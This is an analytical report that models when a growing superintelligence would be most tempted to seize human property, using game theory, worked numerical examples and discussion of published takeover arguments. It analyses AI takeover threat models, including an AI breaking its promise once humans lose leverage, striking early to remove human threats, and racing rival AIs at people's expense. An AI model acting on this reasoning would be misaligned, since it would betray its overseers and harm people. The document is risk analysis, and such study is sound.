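# Whether a growing superintelligence is most tempted to seize human property at an intermediate stage

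## The question and the terms needed to answer it

In the literature on AI safety, a superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. One of the older worries is that it would take what humans own. Whether it would do so may depend on how far it has grown, because its reasons for restraint can change. At first it has reason to hold back because it needs people to keep the power on, but once it has factories across the solar system, the reason is that it hardly needs anything on Earth.

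A hypothetical AI runs mines, factories and data centres. Years ago, when it still relied on people for electricity and repairs, it promised never to take anything humans owned, including their land, power stations and shares. It no longer needs people for either. No court, army or rival AI can punish it for breaking the promise, and it has no fondness for the people it made the promise to. At what point in its growth would it gain most from breaking the promise?

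There are four candidate answers.

- The temptation peaks in the middle. At first humans can hurt the AI badly if it steals, and much later their property adds next to nothing to what it already has, so seizure pays best somewhere in between.
- The temptation rises steadily. Each gain in strength makes seizure cheaper and nothing makes the prize less welcome, a worry close to the one in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), a formal model of humans and AIs.
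- The temptation falls steadily. Human property matters most to an AI that has little, and it becomes less worth the trouble with every doubling of the AI's wealth; Hanson (2016), in *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*, pictures machine minds that could buy up most of the planet and can't be bothered.
- The temptation rises to a plateau. Once humans can no longer resist, the AI wants their property and goes on wanting it however rich it becomes, as Eliezer Yudkowsky maintains in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024).

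### Expropriation, temptation, leverage and stake

Expropriation means taking what another party holds without its consent and without paying for it. An AI that buys a coal field at the market price has not expropriated anyone, even if the sellers later regret the deal. A sale under threat at a token price is part purchase and part expropriation. Expropriation can also be partial, as when an AI takes a tenth of the world's farmland and leaves the rest.

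No AI system can legally own property today. Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose that right as a reform in a law review article, and four US states have banned legal personhood for AI, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*. In this report, an AI's "own" resources are therefore those it can in fact direct, regardless of who legally owns them.

Temptation is how much more the AI would gain by seizing human property than by keeping the bargain. It requires no greed or malice. Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, illustrates this with the paperclip maximizer, a stock example of an AI that wants only to maximize the number of paperclips. Such an AI would prefer to own everything, but it would first work out whether revolt or honest work would yield more paperclips, allowing for the risk of losing.

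Temptation can be absolute or relative to the AI's own wealth. Suppose that human property is worth 100, that seizing it costs nothing, and that humans have nothing else to offer. Seizing it would double the wealth of an AI worth 100 but add only 1% to the wealth of an AI worth 10,000. The absolute temptation is 100 in both cases, while the relative temptation drops from 100% to 1%. If the AI has an insatiable goal, meaning one for which extra resources never lose their value, the absolute figure is the natural one to use, since 100 more units of steel make just as many paperclips for a rich AI as for a poor one. The relative figure matters more if seizing carries a proportional cost, one that grows with the AI's own wealth, such as a small chance of losing everything. People who expect temptation to fall steadily and people who expect it to plateau disagree partly about which figure determines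 whether an AI would act.

Human leverage is what humans can make the AI lose if it seizes their property. They can harm it through sabotage or war, or they can withhold something it needs. Withholding works only while the AI needs people. Assadi reads Salib and Goldstein as assuming that AIs will want to hire humans for jobs such as maintaining data centres. Humans lose that kind of leverage when machines can do the maintenance.

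Humans' power to do damage could last longer. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), an episode of the AI-safety podcast AXRP, Assadi points out that weaker groups, such as insurgents, often do a lot of damage in wars they lose. The host, Daniel Filan, adds that humans will have more to wreck as the AIs' possessions become more valuable, but that the AIs might also be much better at security. Human leverage may therefore not decline smoothly, and it could even rise for a while if an AI builds valuable things faster than it learns to guard them.

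Assadi's main argument is that AIs with property of their own would hesitate to rob humans because each would fear being robbed next. This restraint resembles leverage but is distinct from it, because the deterrent comes from other AIs and would work even if humans could do nothing. Assadi says it also depends on there being many AIs, because a single system that could overpower humanity alone would have "no instrumental reason not to steal everything". The AI in the opening example is such a system.

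The relative stake is human-held resources divided by the AI's own resources. In the numerical example, it starts at 1 and falls to 0.01. People who expect temptation to fade usually assume this decline. It happens if human-held resources are something like land, which stays the same size while the AI grows, but it may not happen if humans own shares in the growing economy. In an interview by Wilbin, the computer scientist David Duvenaud describes a small remnant of humans who might nominally own a machine economy hundreds or thousands of times the size of today's. He doubts that their claim would be secure. They would hold enormous wealth without producing anything or making any decisions.

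The middle window is the period in which human leverage has collapsed but the relative stake is still large. It exists only if leverage collapses before the stake becomes small. If human property becomes relatively trivial while people can still do serious harm, the AI will have little reason to seize it by the time it can do so safely.

### Three motives for moving against humans

Taking their property is only one reason an AI might attack people. It might also want to remove a threat, since anyone who can switch it off, retrain it or bomb its data centres can stop it from achieving its goals. And it might want to stop humans from building a rival superintelligence with different goals, which could contest everything the first one has.

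These motives follow different timelines. The wish to remove a threat is strongest while humans are strong and can best resist theft, and it weakens as they lose leverage. The worry about rivals can last longer. In the discussion under *Economic Topology, ASI, and the Separation Equilibrium*, a forum post that predicts that humans and artificial superintelligence (ASI) will drift into separate economies, a reader asked whether the first superintelligence would have to interfere with humanity to prevent more from being built. The post's author thought it would have to only if people set out, after the separation, to build new ones to serve human purposes. The first system would then start to see human territory as a threat rather than as irrelevant.

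People who own only a small share of all resources are not protected from a superintelligence that would seize property to prevent rivals. Even if they hold just a millionth of all resources, they are still dangerous to it if that is enough to train a rival.

The middle-peak claim and its three competitors concern only an AI's desire for resources, so actions taken for other motives are weak evidence for or against them. An AI that struck early to disarm the people who could shut it down would not refute the middle-peak claim, and an AI that confiscated a chip factory to keep a competitor from using it would reveal little about how much it wanted the chips.

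### When keeping a promise pays

A promise has little force between parties who meet only once. Salib and Goldstein model humans and AIs under present law as players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would do better at peace. Repeated dealings can change the result, because a party that cheats today may lose future gains. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, applies this kind of reasoning even to a superintelligence with no long-term stake in humanity, arguing that because people can withhold their future output, it has reason to trade with them on credit instead of stealing.

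The basic condition is short. Let $G$ be the one-off gain from seizing and $v$ the benefit that the AI draws each year from dealing with humans. Let $\delta$ be the discount factor, the value today of one unit received next year, which lies between 0 and 1. If the first benefit arrives now and $v$ never changes, the AI does best to keep its promise as long as

$$G \le v + \delta v + \delta^2 v + \dots = \frac{v}{1-\delta}$$

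With a discount factor of 0.9, continued dealings are worth $10v$, so seizing is the better choice if it would bring in more than ten years' worth of benefits.

Often the yearly benefit will not stay constant. If it grows at a rate $g$, the right-hand side becomes $v/(1-\delta(1+g))$. Growth of 5% a year raises the value of continued dealings to about $18.2v$, and shrinkage of 20% a year cuts it to about $3.6v$. Suppose that seizing would gain the AI $12v$. It keeps its promise in the growing case and breaks it in the constant and shrinking ones, although the prize, the AI's patience and this year's benefit are the same in all three. (The formula works only while $\delta(1+g)$ is below 1. With a discount factor of 0.9 and growth above about 11% a year, the sum has no limit, and no finite one-off gain would justify a breach.)

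The discount factor also includes the risk that the relationship ends for some unrelated reason. A 5% chance of that each year lowers the effective factor from 0.9 to 0.855, and the value of the constant stream falls from $10v$ to about $6.9v$. An AI that expects the relationship to end anyway therefore has less reason to honour it.

If humans can also inflict damage worth $C$, the damage counts against seizing in the same way as the lost dealings. With a constant benefit, the absolute temptation is then

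$$G - C - \frac{v}{1-\delta}$$

The last two terms are the two kinds of human leverage, imposed costs and withheld benefits. In the opening example $C$ is zero by assumption, so only future dealings give a reason to keep the promise. When humans become what Assadi calls "pure rentiers", people who live off their property and supply no useful work, $v$ may go to zero as well. Any positive gain is then enough to make seizure worthwhile, unless other AIs object.

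The shrinking case seems the natural one for an AI that is outgrowing its need for people. It shows how an AI can lose its reason to keep a promise even if its goals stay the same. Suppose the yearly benefit starts at $v$ and shrinks by 20% a year, while seizing brings in a fixed $2v$. Today continued dealings are worth $3.6v$, so the AI does better by keeping its promise. Three years later they are worth about $1.8v$, and seizing is worth more than keeping the promise forever.

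The condition compares seizing now with never seizing, but an AI that nobody can punish can also seize later, so the condition doesn't settle when the AI would act. Delaying a gain of $2v$ by one year reduces its value to the AI by a tenth, or $0.2v$. In the third year, when the temptation turns positive, the AI still gets about $0.5v$ from its dealings with humans, so it does better to wait. A patient AI acts in year eight, when the yearly benefit has dropped below $0.2v$. This delay assumes that the prize stays the same and the opportunity stays open. If the property would earn a return in the AI's hands, or if a rival might grab it first, the AI loses more by waiting and acts sooner.

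People can make this calculation too, which creates a commitment problem. A party that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms later. Even if the promise is sincere, the other side doubts whether the terms will still suit that party in year eight. A device that enforced the promise would solve the problem, but *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* identifies two difficulties. The device has to bind a party that may later be clever enough to evade enforcement, and its terms depend on each side's bargaining power when they are negotiated. Such a device is therefore most likely to work if humans secure it while they still have leverage.

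### Where the middle-peak claim comes from

No published paper seems to state the full middle-peak claim, that a growing superintelligence's temptation to seize human property rises, peaks and then falls. The rise and the fall are each familiar separately. Writers on AI risk have long described a system that behaves well while it is weak and attacks once it is strong. Others have long replied that a sufficiently advanced system would have better sources of matter and energy than a small inhabited planet.

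The closest match is an exchange in the comments on the post about separate economies. The Alignment Forum's *Singularity* page lists the post's author as mkualquiera, and the post probably dates from early 2025. A reader objected that humans need many things that a superintelligence would probably also want. Mkualquiera agreed, adding that this was "more true at the early stages", when the system's technology is roughly level with ours, and that it might later want things nobody can now imagine. In context, the remark implies that competition is greatest near the beginning, which fits the steady fall better than a middle peak.

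Elsewhere in the thread, mkualquiera lists "early-stage resource constraints" among the conditions under which peaceful separation would fail. The commenter calls those conditions unlikely, which seems hard to reconcile with an admission in the same discussion that the transition would be extremely dangerous.

Another reader comes closer to a middle peak. They could imagine a mature superintelligence with no use for anything humans want, but saw no reason to expect people to survive until then. They thought the system might black out the sun across the planet for "a year or ten" to gain computing power, then use that power to learn how to do without other biospheres. An AI at that stage could take everything but would not yet be advanced enough to be indifferent to it. This is the middle window, though the reader doesn't call it that.

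Neither writer explains why the temptation to seize human property would rise before it falls. Mkualquiera mentions human resistance, but as a reason for a superintelligence to help people, using few resources, so that they don't become desperate. Nobody in the exchange suggests that a younger AI would hold back for fear of what people could do to it, or that this fear would fade before its desire for their property did.

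## A growing AI and a fixed human estate: how a middle peak arises

Simple arithmetic shows that if an AI grows fast while the human estate stays fixed and humans' power to punish theft shrinks, the AI's temptation to seize the estate rises before it falls. The example below is this report's own. It uses round numbers to make the rise and fall easy to see, and its dates are not forecasts.

Human property, $H$, is worth 1 throughout. The AI's wealth, $A$, starts at 0.01 and doubles every year. The cost to the AI of seizing everything, $C$, starts at 10 and halves every six months. After $t$ years, then,

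$$H = 1, \qquad A = 0.01 \times 2^{t}, \qquad C = 10 \times 4^{-t}$$

$C$ now stands for both kinds of human leverage together, the damage that people can do and the future dealings that they can withhold, so it can start at a thousand times the AI's wealth. An AI worth only 0.01 today can still lose 10 in later earnings if it robs the customers it depends on. Besides withholding their output, people could leave a predatory AI for a rival, as Thompson points out in *Some economics of artificial superintelligence*.

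The absolute temptation is $H - C$, and the relative temptation is $(H - C)/A$.

| Year | AI's wealth $A$ | Cost of seizing $C$ | Absolute temptation $H - C$ | Relative temptation $(H - C)/A$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 10 | −9 | −900 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 2.5 | −1.5 | −75 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 9.4 |
| 2.5 | 0.057 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 12.2 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 10.5 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 3.1 |
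| 10 | 10.24 | about 0 | 1.00 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 10,486 | about 0 | 1.00 | 0.0001 |

Seizing human property would lose the AI money until year 1.7, when $C$ drops below 1. The relative temptation then rises sharply and peaks near year 2.5, in the middle window. At that point the relative stake is about 18, meaning that humans own about 18 times as much as the AI, and seizure would bring the AI about 12 times its own wealth. By year 10, seizure would bring it only a tenth of its wealth.

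These figures compare seizing now with never seizing. Whether the peak is also the best time to seize depends on what the AI could do with the property afterwards.

### The rule for the peak

Relative temptation is the net prize $H - C$ divided by the AI's size, so it rises while the prize grows by a larger percentage than the AI does, and falls afterwards. Between years 2 and 3 the prize grows by 125% and the AI by 100%, so relative temptation rises slightly. Between years 3 and 4 the AI doubles again, but the prize grows by only 14% because the cost has almost no further to fall.

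If the AI grows at a continuous rate $g$ and the cost of seizing shrinks at a continuous rate $c$, the growth rate of the relative temptation is

$$\frac{c\,C}{H - C} - g$$

This is zero, and the temptation is at its highest, when

$$\frac{C}{H} = \frac{g}{c + g}$$

In the example, the cost halves twice in the time the AI takes to double, so $c$ is twice $g$. The peak comes when the cost has fallen to a third of the prize.

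At the peak, people are therefore weak but can still make the AI forfeit a third of what it would take. If their leverage shrank only as fast as the AI grew, the peak would come earlier in the decline of their leverage, with half the value of what the AI would take still at risk. The condition doesn't include the AI's starting wealth, so an AI that began with 1 instead of 0.01 would reach its peak in the same month, but the peak would be a hundred times lower, at about 0.12.

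The assumption that $C$ shrinks to nothing is a strong one. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel doubt it in a related setting, where ordinary citizens face a rich elite. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, they argue that "real power" can come from being needed for production or from being able to destroy, and that the ability to destroy may stay widespread after human labour has lost its value. A rich elite may be easier to hurt than a superintelligence. But if $C$ levels off at 0.5 instead of zero in the example, the relative temptation peaks at only 4.4, near year 2.9. If $C$ levels off anywhere above 1, seizing is never worthwhile, so there is no middle window.

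### The AI in year 20

By year 20 the AI is worth 10,486, and the human estate would add about a hundredth of one percent. An AI with an insatiable goal still prefers 10,487 to 10,486.

Any argument that an AI would leave us alone because our property would be trivial to it is weak here, because only the relative temptation has fallen. The absolute temptation rises from −9 to 0.99 by year 5, then keeps rising towards 1. The fall in relative temptation gives such an AI no reason to hold back unless seizing has some downside that grows along with the AI.

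Suppose that seizing carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing everything, perhaps because it might set off a war that the AI doesn't expect. The expected loss is then about $0.001A$, which is almost nothing for the small AI of year 2.5. When $A$ reaches 1,000, in year 16.6, the expected loss is 1, the value of the whole human estate. (Strictly, the AI would lose the seized property too, so the expected loss is $0.001(A + 1)$ and the threshold is 999.) From then on, the expected loss from seizing exceeds the gain, even for an AI that always wants more.

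With a proportional cost of $kA$, the AI gains from seizing only while

$$\frac{H - C}{A} > k$$

So the relative temptation matters to an insatiable AI only in comparison with $k$. If $k$ is zero, the relative temptation can keep falling indefinitely without making any difference.

Adding the proportional cost doesn't move the peak of the relative temptation, because it lowers the ratio by the same 0.001 at every date. The absolute temptation now has a peak too, near year 7, but it is nearly flat, staying above 0.9 from year 3.3 to year 13.3. Two people could therefore agree on every number here and still disagree about the timing of the danger. One using the relative measure could say that the danger is greatest in year 2.5, while another using the absolute measure saw a steady danger from year 3 to year 13.

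The date when seizing stops being worthwhile is very sensitive to $k$. A 1% risk of losing everything moves it up to year 13.3, and a one-in-a-million risk delays it to year 26.6. For the temptation to end, the risk also has to persist. If the AI gets better at seizing property safely, so that the chance of disaster halves each time its wealth doubles, $kA$ never grows and the temptation never ends.

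Filan's point on AXRP that richer AIs have more that could be wrecked would be a cost of this kind. Assadi's argument that AIs would fear being robbed next might be another. Whether any real cost would behave this way when the AI is a million times richer is a separate dispute.

With a proportional cost, there may be no middle window. If $C$ halves every five years instead of every six months, it doesn't fall to 1 until year 16.6. By then the AI is worth 1,000, and the risk of losing everything already cancels out the prize. Faster growth brings the AI to that point sooner, so it doesn't necessarily make the middle period more dangerous, though whatever makes an AI grow faster would probably also make human leverage collapse faster.

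### When extra wealth matters less

An AI's goal could do some of the same work. Suppose that each doubling of its wealth is worth the same to the AI, so that going from 1 to 2 matters as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. The natural logarithm has this property. Once seizing pays at all, the AI's gain from it is

$$\ln(A + H - C) - \ln A = \ln\left(1 + \frac{H - C}{A}\right)$$

This depends only on the relative temptation, so it also peaks near year 2.5. An AI like this gives very little weight to the absolute number of factories it could take.

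Diminishing returns alone do not end the temptation. In year 20 the gain from seizing is still about 0.0001 on this scale, and an AI that loses nothing by seizing will do it. But as the gain shrinks, even a small, fixed reluctance eventually outweighs it. For example, an AI might have a slight distaste for breaking its word that stays at 0.001 on the same scale however rich it gets. The gain from seizing drops below that when $A$ reaches about 1,000, in year 16.6.

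That is the same date as for the one-in-a-thousand risk, and for the same reason. Because of diminishing returns, a scruple of 0.001 on the logarithmic scale deters this AI as much as losing about a thousandth of its wealth would, however much wealth it has. Growth therefore makes seizing the human estate less tempting. Growth doesn't have this effect on an insatiable AI with a fixed scruple. If the scruple is worth less to it than the human estate in year 5, it still is in year 20.

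In an intermediate case, the AI values wealth in proportion to its square root. Extra resources then lose their value more slowly, and the temptation peaks near year 3.3. The peak comes later as the goal gets closer to insatiable, and disappears when the goal is fully insatiable.

Competition might produce AIs that treat wealth in this way. Trammell and Patel discuss the Kelly rule, a formula for investing to maximize the expected logarithm of wealth. Under stylized conditions, if everyone saves at the same rate and can make the same investments, the people who roughly follow this rule end up owning nearly everything. Investors who take bigger gambles do better on average, but only because a few of them win enormously, while almost all go bust. If the same holds among AIs, those still rich after a long time might be the ones that act as if they had a logarithmic goal, whatever their ultimate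 goals are.

This is some reason to expect a rich AI to avoid gambling with its fortune, but not to expect it to turn down property it could take at no risk, since a Kelly investor accepts any riskless gain.

### The other shapes

The rival claims come out of the same example with small changes.

If humans have no leverage from the start, so that $C$ is always zero, the relative temptation never rises. It begins at 100 and halves every year. This steady fall fits an AI that overtakes humanity so suddenly that it never needs or fears people. The absolute temptation stays at 1 on every date, so the fall in relative temptation would be little comfort if the AI is insatiable.

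If we restore human leverage and leave out the proportional cost, the absolute temptation rises every year, which fits the claim of a steady rise. But nearly all of the rise is over by year 5, so anyone who began watching then would call it a plateau. The temptation of an insatiable AI with nothing to fear would therefore appear to rise steadily at first and then to plateau.

A plateau in the relative temptation takes a different change. Suppose that human property isn't a fixed estate but a set of shares that double in value every year, just as the AI's own wealth does. The relative stake then stays at 100 for ever, and the relative temptation is

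$$100 - 1000 \times 8^{-t}$$

It turns positive in year 1.1, passes 98 in year 3 and levels off at 100. A one-in-a-thousand risk of losing everything would not deter this AI, because humans still own a hundred times what it has to lose. The risk would have to be about 99% to deter it. Seizure might also be simple in practice if the shares are in companies that the AI runs, because it could stop paying the dividends.

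Even a small holding of shares changes the result. If a tenth of the human estate starts out in shares and the rest never grows, the relative temptation peaks at about 20 near year 2.5, much as before, but then falls towards 10 instead of zero. In general, it falls towards 100 times the fraction that began as shares. It can fall below 0.001, the point at which a one-in-a-thousand risk deters the AI, only if shares make up less than a hundred-thousandth of the estate at the start. What the fixed-estate example implies about safety in year 17 therefore holds only if people own almost nothing that grows as fast as the AI.

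### Would human property stay fixed?

People are debating who will own the world's capital after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all human work. The debate is mostly about inequality among people, but the same arithmetic applies to inequality between people and AIs.

In Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Scott Alexander describes the argument, which he then questions, that if everyone has an equally good AI to manage their investments, everyone earns the same return and keeps the same share of total wealth. If the AIs are investors too, the total human share also stays constant, which produces the plateau.

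According to Trammell and Patel, this requires everyone to pay the same tax rate, suffer no shocks to their wealth, save the same fraction of their income and earn the same return. They think the last two conditions will fail, because the rich tend to save more and have access to better investments. In the past the gap partly corrected itself, since extra capital made workers scarcer and raised their wages. They argue that this correction stops once machines can replace workers, and whoever saves most pulls further ahead.

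An AI with an insatiable goal and no living expenses would save about as much as any investor could, so human holdings would probably fall behind, but perhaps not quickly. Trammell and Patel mention that American foundations must spend at least 5% of their assets each year. If all of humanity invested as well as the AI and spent at that rate, the relative temptation in the example would peak at about 84 near year 3, then fall by 5% a year, dropping below 0.001 only around year 224. There would still be a middle peak, because that only requires human wealth to grow more slowly than the AI's, but the dangerous period after it would last more than two centuries instead of 14 years.

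The human share could also depend on how the AIs differ in their alignment with humans. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, the share can hold steady if all the AIs are equally aligned, but the proof that it declines requires only one AI whose alignment is below a threshold.

In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) objects that Trammell and Patel take human ownership for granted. If the law lets AIs own property, he expects them to end up with all the capital, because the best returns would go to them. If humans were not losing their wealth fast enough, he would expect AIs to coordinate to take it while continuing to respect each other's property, and he says this has often happened to groups with a lot of wealth and little power. On this view, the humans who keep up with the machine economy should worry most. The share-owning version of the example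 supports his claim about the incentive, but it doesn't show whether many AIs would manage to coordinate.

People own a mixture of assets. Assadi, a guest on AXRP, imagines them holding land, ordinary companies, the companies that make AIs, and the suppliers of data and computing power, almost anything except the AIs themselves. Most households today own little of the fast-growing assets. According to Trammell and Patel, about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is real estate, and 42% of Americans had no stocks in 2022. Their homes come close to being a fixed estate. To an AI they may be worth even less than that, because a cheap house is no use for making chips or robots, and most of its price is for the building or for being near other people. An AI that wanted space for solar panels would presumably start with land like pasture in Montana, where the price of the median American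 house buys over 400 acres.

Human property as a whole is different, because some people own a great many shares. Those shares very likely make up at least a hundred-thousandth of the total. A fixed $H$ therefore describes the property of many families fairly well, but not that of humanity as a whole.

Even a fixed amount of land need not have a fixed value. According to Trammell and Patel, natural resources now earn about 5% of the world's income. They expect this share to stay low, perhaps for a long time, but presumably to approach 100% if solar panels and robot factories eventually fill the planet. Suppose that humans own all the land and minerals, the AI owns everything else, and each asset is priced according to what it earns. The relative stake is then about 0.05 when resources earn 5% of income, and 1 when they earn 50%. The stake would rise as the AI grew, and the temptation could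 climb again long after the first peak. The temptation would fall only once the AI could get its materials and energy more cheaply elsewhere, such as in space.

The "dual economy" model in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) comes closer to a fixed estate. Humans and autonomous AIs each build up their own machines, and the AIs respect human property. The human economy is relatively stagnant while the AI economy booms, so the AIs' share of all capital approaches 100%. The human share therefore shrinks, as the middle-peak claim requires. But Growiec and colleagues warn that the two economies share a finite planet and may come into conflict over energy, land and minerals, and that sufficiently capable AIs might then take everything. Humans could own a small share of the world's machines but a large share of its land, and the AIs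 might want the land even if they didn't care about the machines.

Some policies that economists propose for this period are designed to stop the human share from falling. One is universal basic capital, which gives every citizen a holding in the economy's capital instead of a cash payment. Growiec and colleagues favour it partly because its value automatically keeps pace with the growing capital stock, whereas a fixed cash income would soon become trivial. Here they assume that nobody has to worry about an AI takeover. If takeover is a risk, the policy also keeps the relative temptation to seize human property high for as long as it succeeds, because the human estate grows instead of staying fixed.

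Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, consider an extreme version that would also add to human leverage. Each citizen would own particular machines fitted with a "kill switch" that could redirect, shut down or even destroy them. They admit this might sound cartoonish, and they want to keep governments and companies answerable to citizens, not to deter a superintelligence.

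Still, the idea is attractive in the example because the leverage grows with the property. If owners could destroy 90% of whatever the AI tried to take, the plateau would drop from 100 to 10, which is still far too high for a small risk to deter the AI. The switches would do more if the AI's own factories depended on the machines that humans could turn off, because the damage would then grow with $A$ and act as a proportional cost. All of this assumes that a device designed by people would keep working against something much cleverer than they are, which seems very doubtful.

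Duvenaud has doubts about human ownership, but he admits in his interview with Wiblin that he has no "slam-dunk" argument against humans collecting some small rent forever. In the example, the AI's incentive to stop paying depends heavily on how that rent is set. If the rent is a fixed amount each year, it soon becomes trivial to the AI, and then even a slight risk in withholding it is enough to keep the AI paying. If it is a fixed percentage of the AI's income, it never becomes trivial, and the AI always has the same reason to stop paying.

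## Seizing early: compound growth and competition between AIs

An AI that would gain from seizing human property at any date must still choose when to do it. Property seized earlier is worth more because the AI has longer to reinvest it. In the running example, the AI's wealth doubles every year. If the seized property grows just as fast, a factory seized in year 3 becomes 128 factories by year 10, while one seized in year 9 becomes only two.

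Against this, people can do more harm early on. Suppose the AI seizes in year $t$ and clears $H - C$. If that sum grows at the AI's own rate $g$, then by some later date $T$ it is worth

$$(H - C)\,e^{g(T-t)}$$

$T$ is the same whichever year the AI chooses, so the best year to seize is the one with the highest $(H - C)e^{-gt}$, the net prize discounted at the AI's growth rate. The AI's wealth $A$ is proportional to $e^{gt}$, so the same year has the highest relative temptation, $(H - C)/A$. Relative temptation therefore determines the best year even for an insatiable AI that faces no proportional cost.

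In the running example, that date is year 2.5. It shifts if the AI grows faster or slower while human leverage still falls at the same pace.

| AI's wealth doubles every | Best moment to seize | Cost of seizing then, as a share of the prize |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | year 3.9 | 5% |
| 1 year | year 2.5 | 33% |
| 3 months | year 2.0 | 67% |
| 1 month | year 1.8 | 86% |

A slow-growing AI loses little by waiting until people are almost harmless. But an AI that doubles every month does best to act within six weeks of the date when seizing human property would first yield a net gain, even though the fight would use up most of the property's value.

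The gain from seizing all human property can also be measured by how much time it saves the AI. Seizing in year 2.5 makes the AI about 13 times as rich at every later date as it would otherwise have been, which saves it 3.7 years of growth. Seizing in year 5 saves two years, in year 10 about seven weeks, and in year 20 a little over an hour.

The AI has a reason to hurry only because property would grow faster in its hands than in human hands. If people's shares doubled every year, as the AI's own holdings did, it would lose nothing by waiting to take them until theft was safer. The shares would remain tempting, but taking them would not be urgent unless somebody else might get to them first.

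### The industrial explosion

How long the early period lasts depends on how quickly an AI could build physical things. Davidson and Hadshar (2025) estimate this speed in *The Industrial Explosion*, which they call a rough research note. They imagine robot factories building more and better robot factories, and expect this loop to start later and run more slowly than the improvement of AI software. Developers can copy a trained AI millions of times at once, but building millions of robots would take years, even with a perfect design.

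At first people do the physical work and AIs direct them, perhaps through cameras and microphones that the workers wear. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold. They multiply a doubling from more productive workers, a tripling from better-run firms and another doubling from office workers who move into manual jobs. The gain comes only once, because there is a limit to how fast people can work. Robots then gradually take over until they can do every physical job, including making more robots. The last stage is nanotechnology, in which extremely small machines do the building, since small things are quicker to make.

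While AI directs human labour, an AI that seized people's property would be taking it from its own workers. The intermediate stage at which seizure might be most tempting probably can't begin until robots have replaced most of those workers, and by then the AI's economy may already be ten times the size of today's.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the speed of robot growth in two ways. One starts from American manufacturing, which in 2022 added about half as much value as its physical capital was worth. At that rate machinery could reproduce itself in roughly two years, and much better management might make this two to four times faster. The other starts from a humanoid robot that costs about $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year. It would pay for itself in five months, but new factories are slow and expensive to build, so the doubling time rises to one or two years. Replacing the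 human engineers and managers with cheap AI labour would cut it to about a year or less. The doubling time is about a year in the main text but "a few years" at the end of the appendix, so the running example's annual doubling is towards the fast end.

They expect growth to accelerate after that, because robots should get cheaper as factories make more of them. In other industries, costs have usually halved after production doubled between one and ten times. For robots, they estimate one to five doublings before the growth rate itself doubles.

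Energy eventually limits the number of robots on Earth. If humanoid robots ran on 5% of the sunlight that reaches the planet and each used as much power as a human body, there could be about 100 trillion of them, more than ten thousand for every person alive. That is roughly a billion times as many humanoids as manufacturers had built by 2025. Extending the cost trends that far gives final doubling times from a few days to less than a second, too wide a range for the method to be much of a guide. Davidson and Hadshar rely more on comparisons with animals: fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. They conclude that robot numbers could eventually double in days or weeks.

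Multiplying anything by a billion takes 30 doublings. If the first takes a year, the growth rate doubles after every one to five doublings, and no doubling takes less than a week, the whole expansion takes between about two and ten years. Davidson and Hadshar don't make this calculation themselves. One slow-to-build component could delay the whole expansion, a worry they raise about their own figures.

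### How long human property would stay a large share

Suppose that people own 99% of the world's machinery when robots first become able to reproduce without help, and an AI controls the other 1%. The AI's machinery doubles in the first year, and its growth rate doubles after every three doublings, while the amount people own stays constant. After 4.7 years, the AI controls half of all machinery. A year later, people own 1%. Without the acceleration, people's share would take 6.6 years to fall from half to 1%.

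An AI would gain the most from seizing factories early in its growth. Davidson and Hadshar expect the early growth in robots to come from converting existing plants, since building new ones costs far more. A car plant might add a lot to the AI's means of production in the first year or two but be obsolete by the sixth.

Existing power stations would lose importance in much the same way if world energy use rose a thousandfold or more, as Davidson and Hadshar think it could. Land would become more important, because once sunlight limits the number of robots, an AI can grow only by covering more of the Earth's surface, using its energy more efficiently or leaving the planet.

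Filling the planet with industry would also endanger people whose property the AI never took, and might make their land worthless to them. Davidson and Hadshar note that producing much more energy than the Earth receives from the sun would make the planet too hot to live on. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* lists boiling the oceans and dismantling the biosphere among the ways industrial expansion could kill people by default, if keeping them alive would take more resources than the AI is willing to use.

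### What a head start is worth if resources are finite

The calculation of the best moment assumes that growth has no limit. If an AI's total wealth does have a limit, having 13 times as much in year 3 lets it reach that limit 3.7 years sooner but doesn't increase the final amount.

Suppose it then expects to use those resources for a million years. A head start of 3.7 years adds less than four parts in a million to the total. In the unlimited version of the example, a one-in-a-thousand risk of losing everything was no deterrent in year 2.5. Here the same risk costs the AI a thousand years of use on average, so seizing to save 3.7 years would be a terrible bargain. Year 2.5 is still the best date for a head start, but the head start is hardly worth having. (The AI could want the estate itself as well, but it can take that later.)

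This objection seems right to me as far as a patient AI with no competitors is concerned.

But if an AI is impatient and values next year's resources at 90% of this year's, reaching the ceiling 3.7 years sooner makes the whole future worth almost 50% more to it.

### Racing other AIs

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepts that growing a few days faster hardly changes what a civilization ends up with. But he argues that a single AI competing with others can win a much larger share of the total by being a few days ahead, and that it may take resources from humans to gain that lead. At the time, he thought this kind of conflict was the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover.

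Suppose two equal AIs are racing to claim everything within reach, and each gets a share proportional to its size. If neither seizes human property, each gets half. If one seizes it in year 2.5 and becomes 13 times as large as the other, that AI gets 93%. The ceiling made a head start nearly worthless to a lone AI, but a head start is valuable here because the gain comes out of the rival's share.

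Whether a few days' lead would matter depends on how fast the AIs grow. If their resources double every year, a three-day lead turns an even split into 50.1% against 49.9%. If they double every week, which Davidson and Hadshar think is eventually possible, the same lead gives the leader 57%. Christiano's point is therefore strongest late in an industrial explosion, or in a war that a small advantage could decide.

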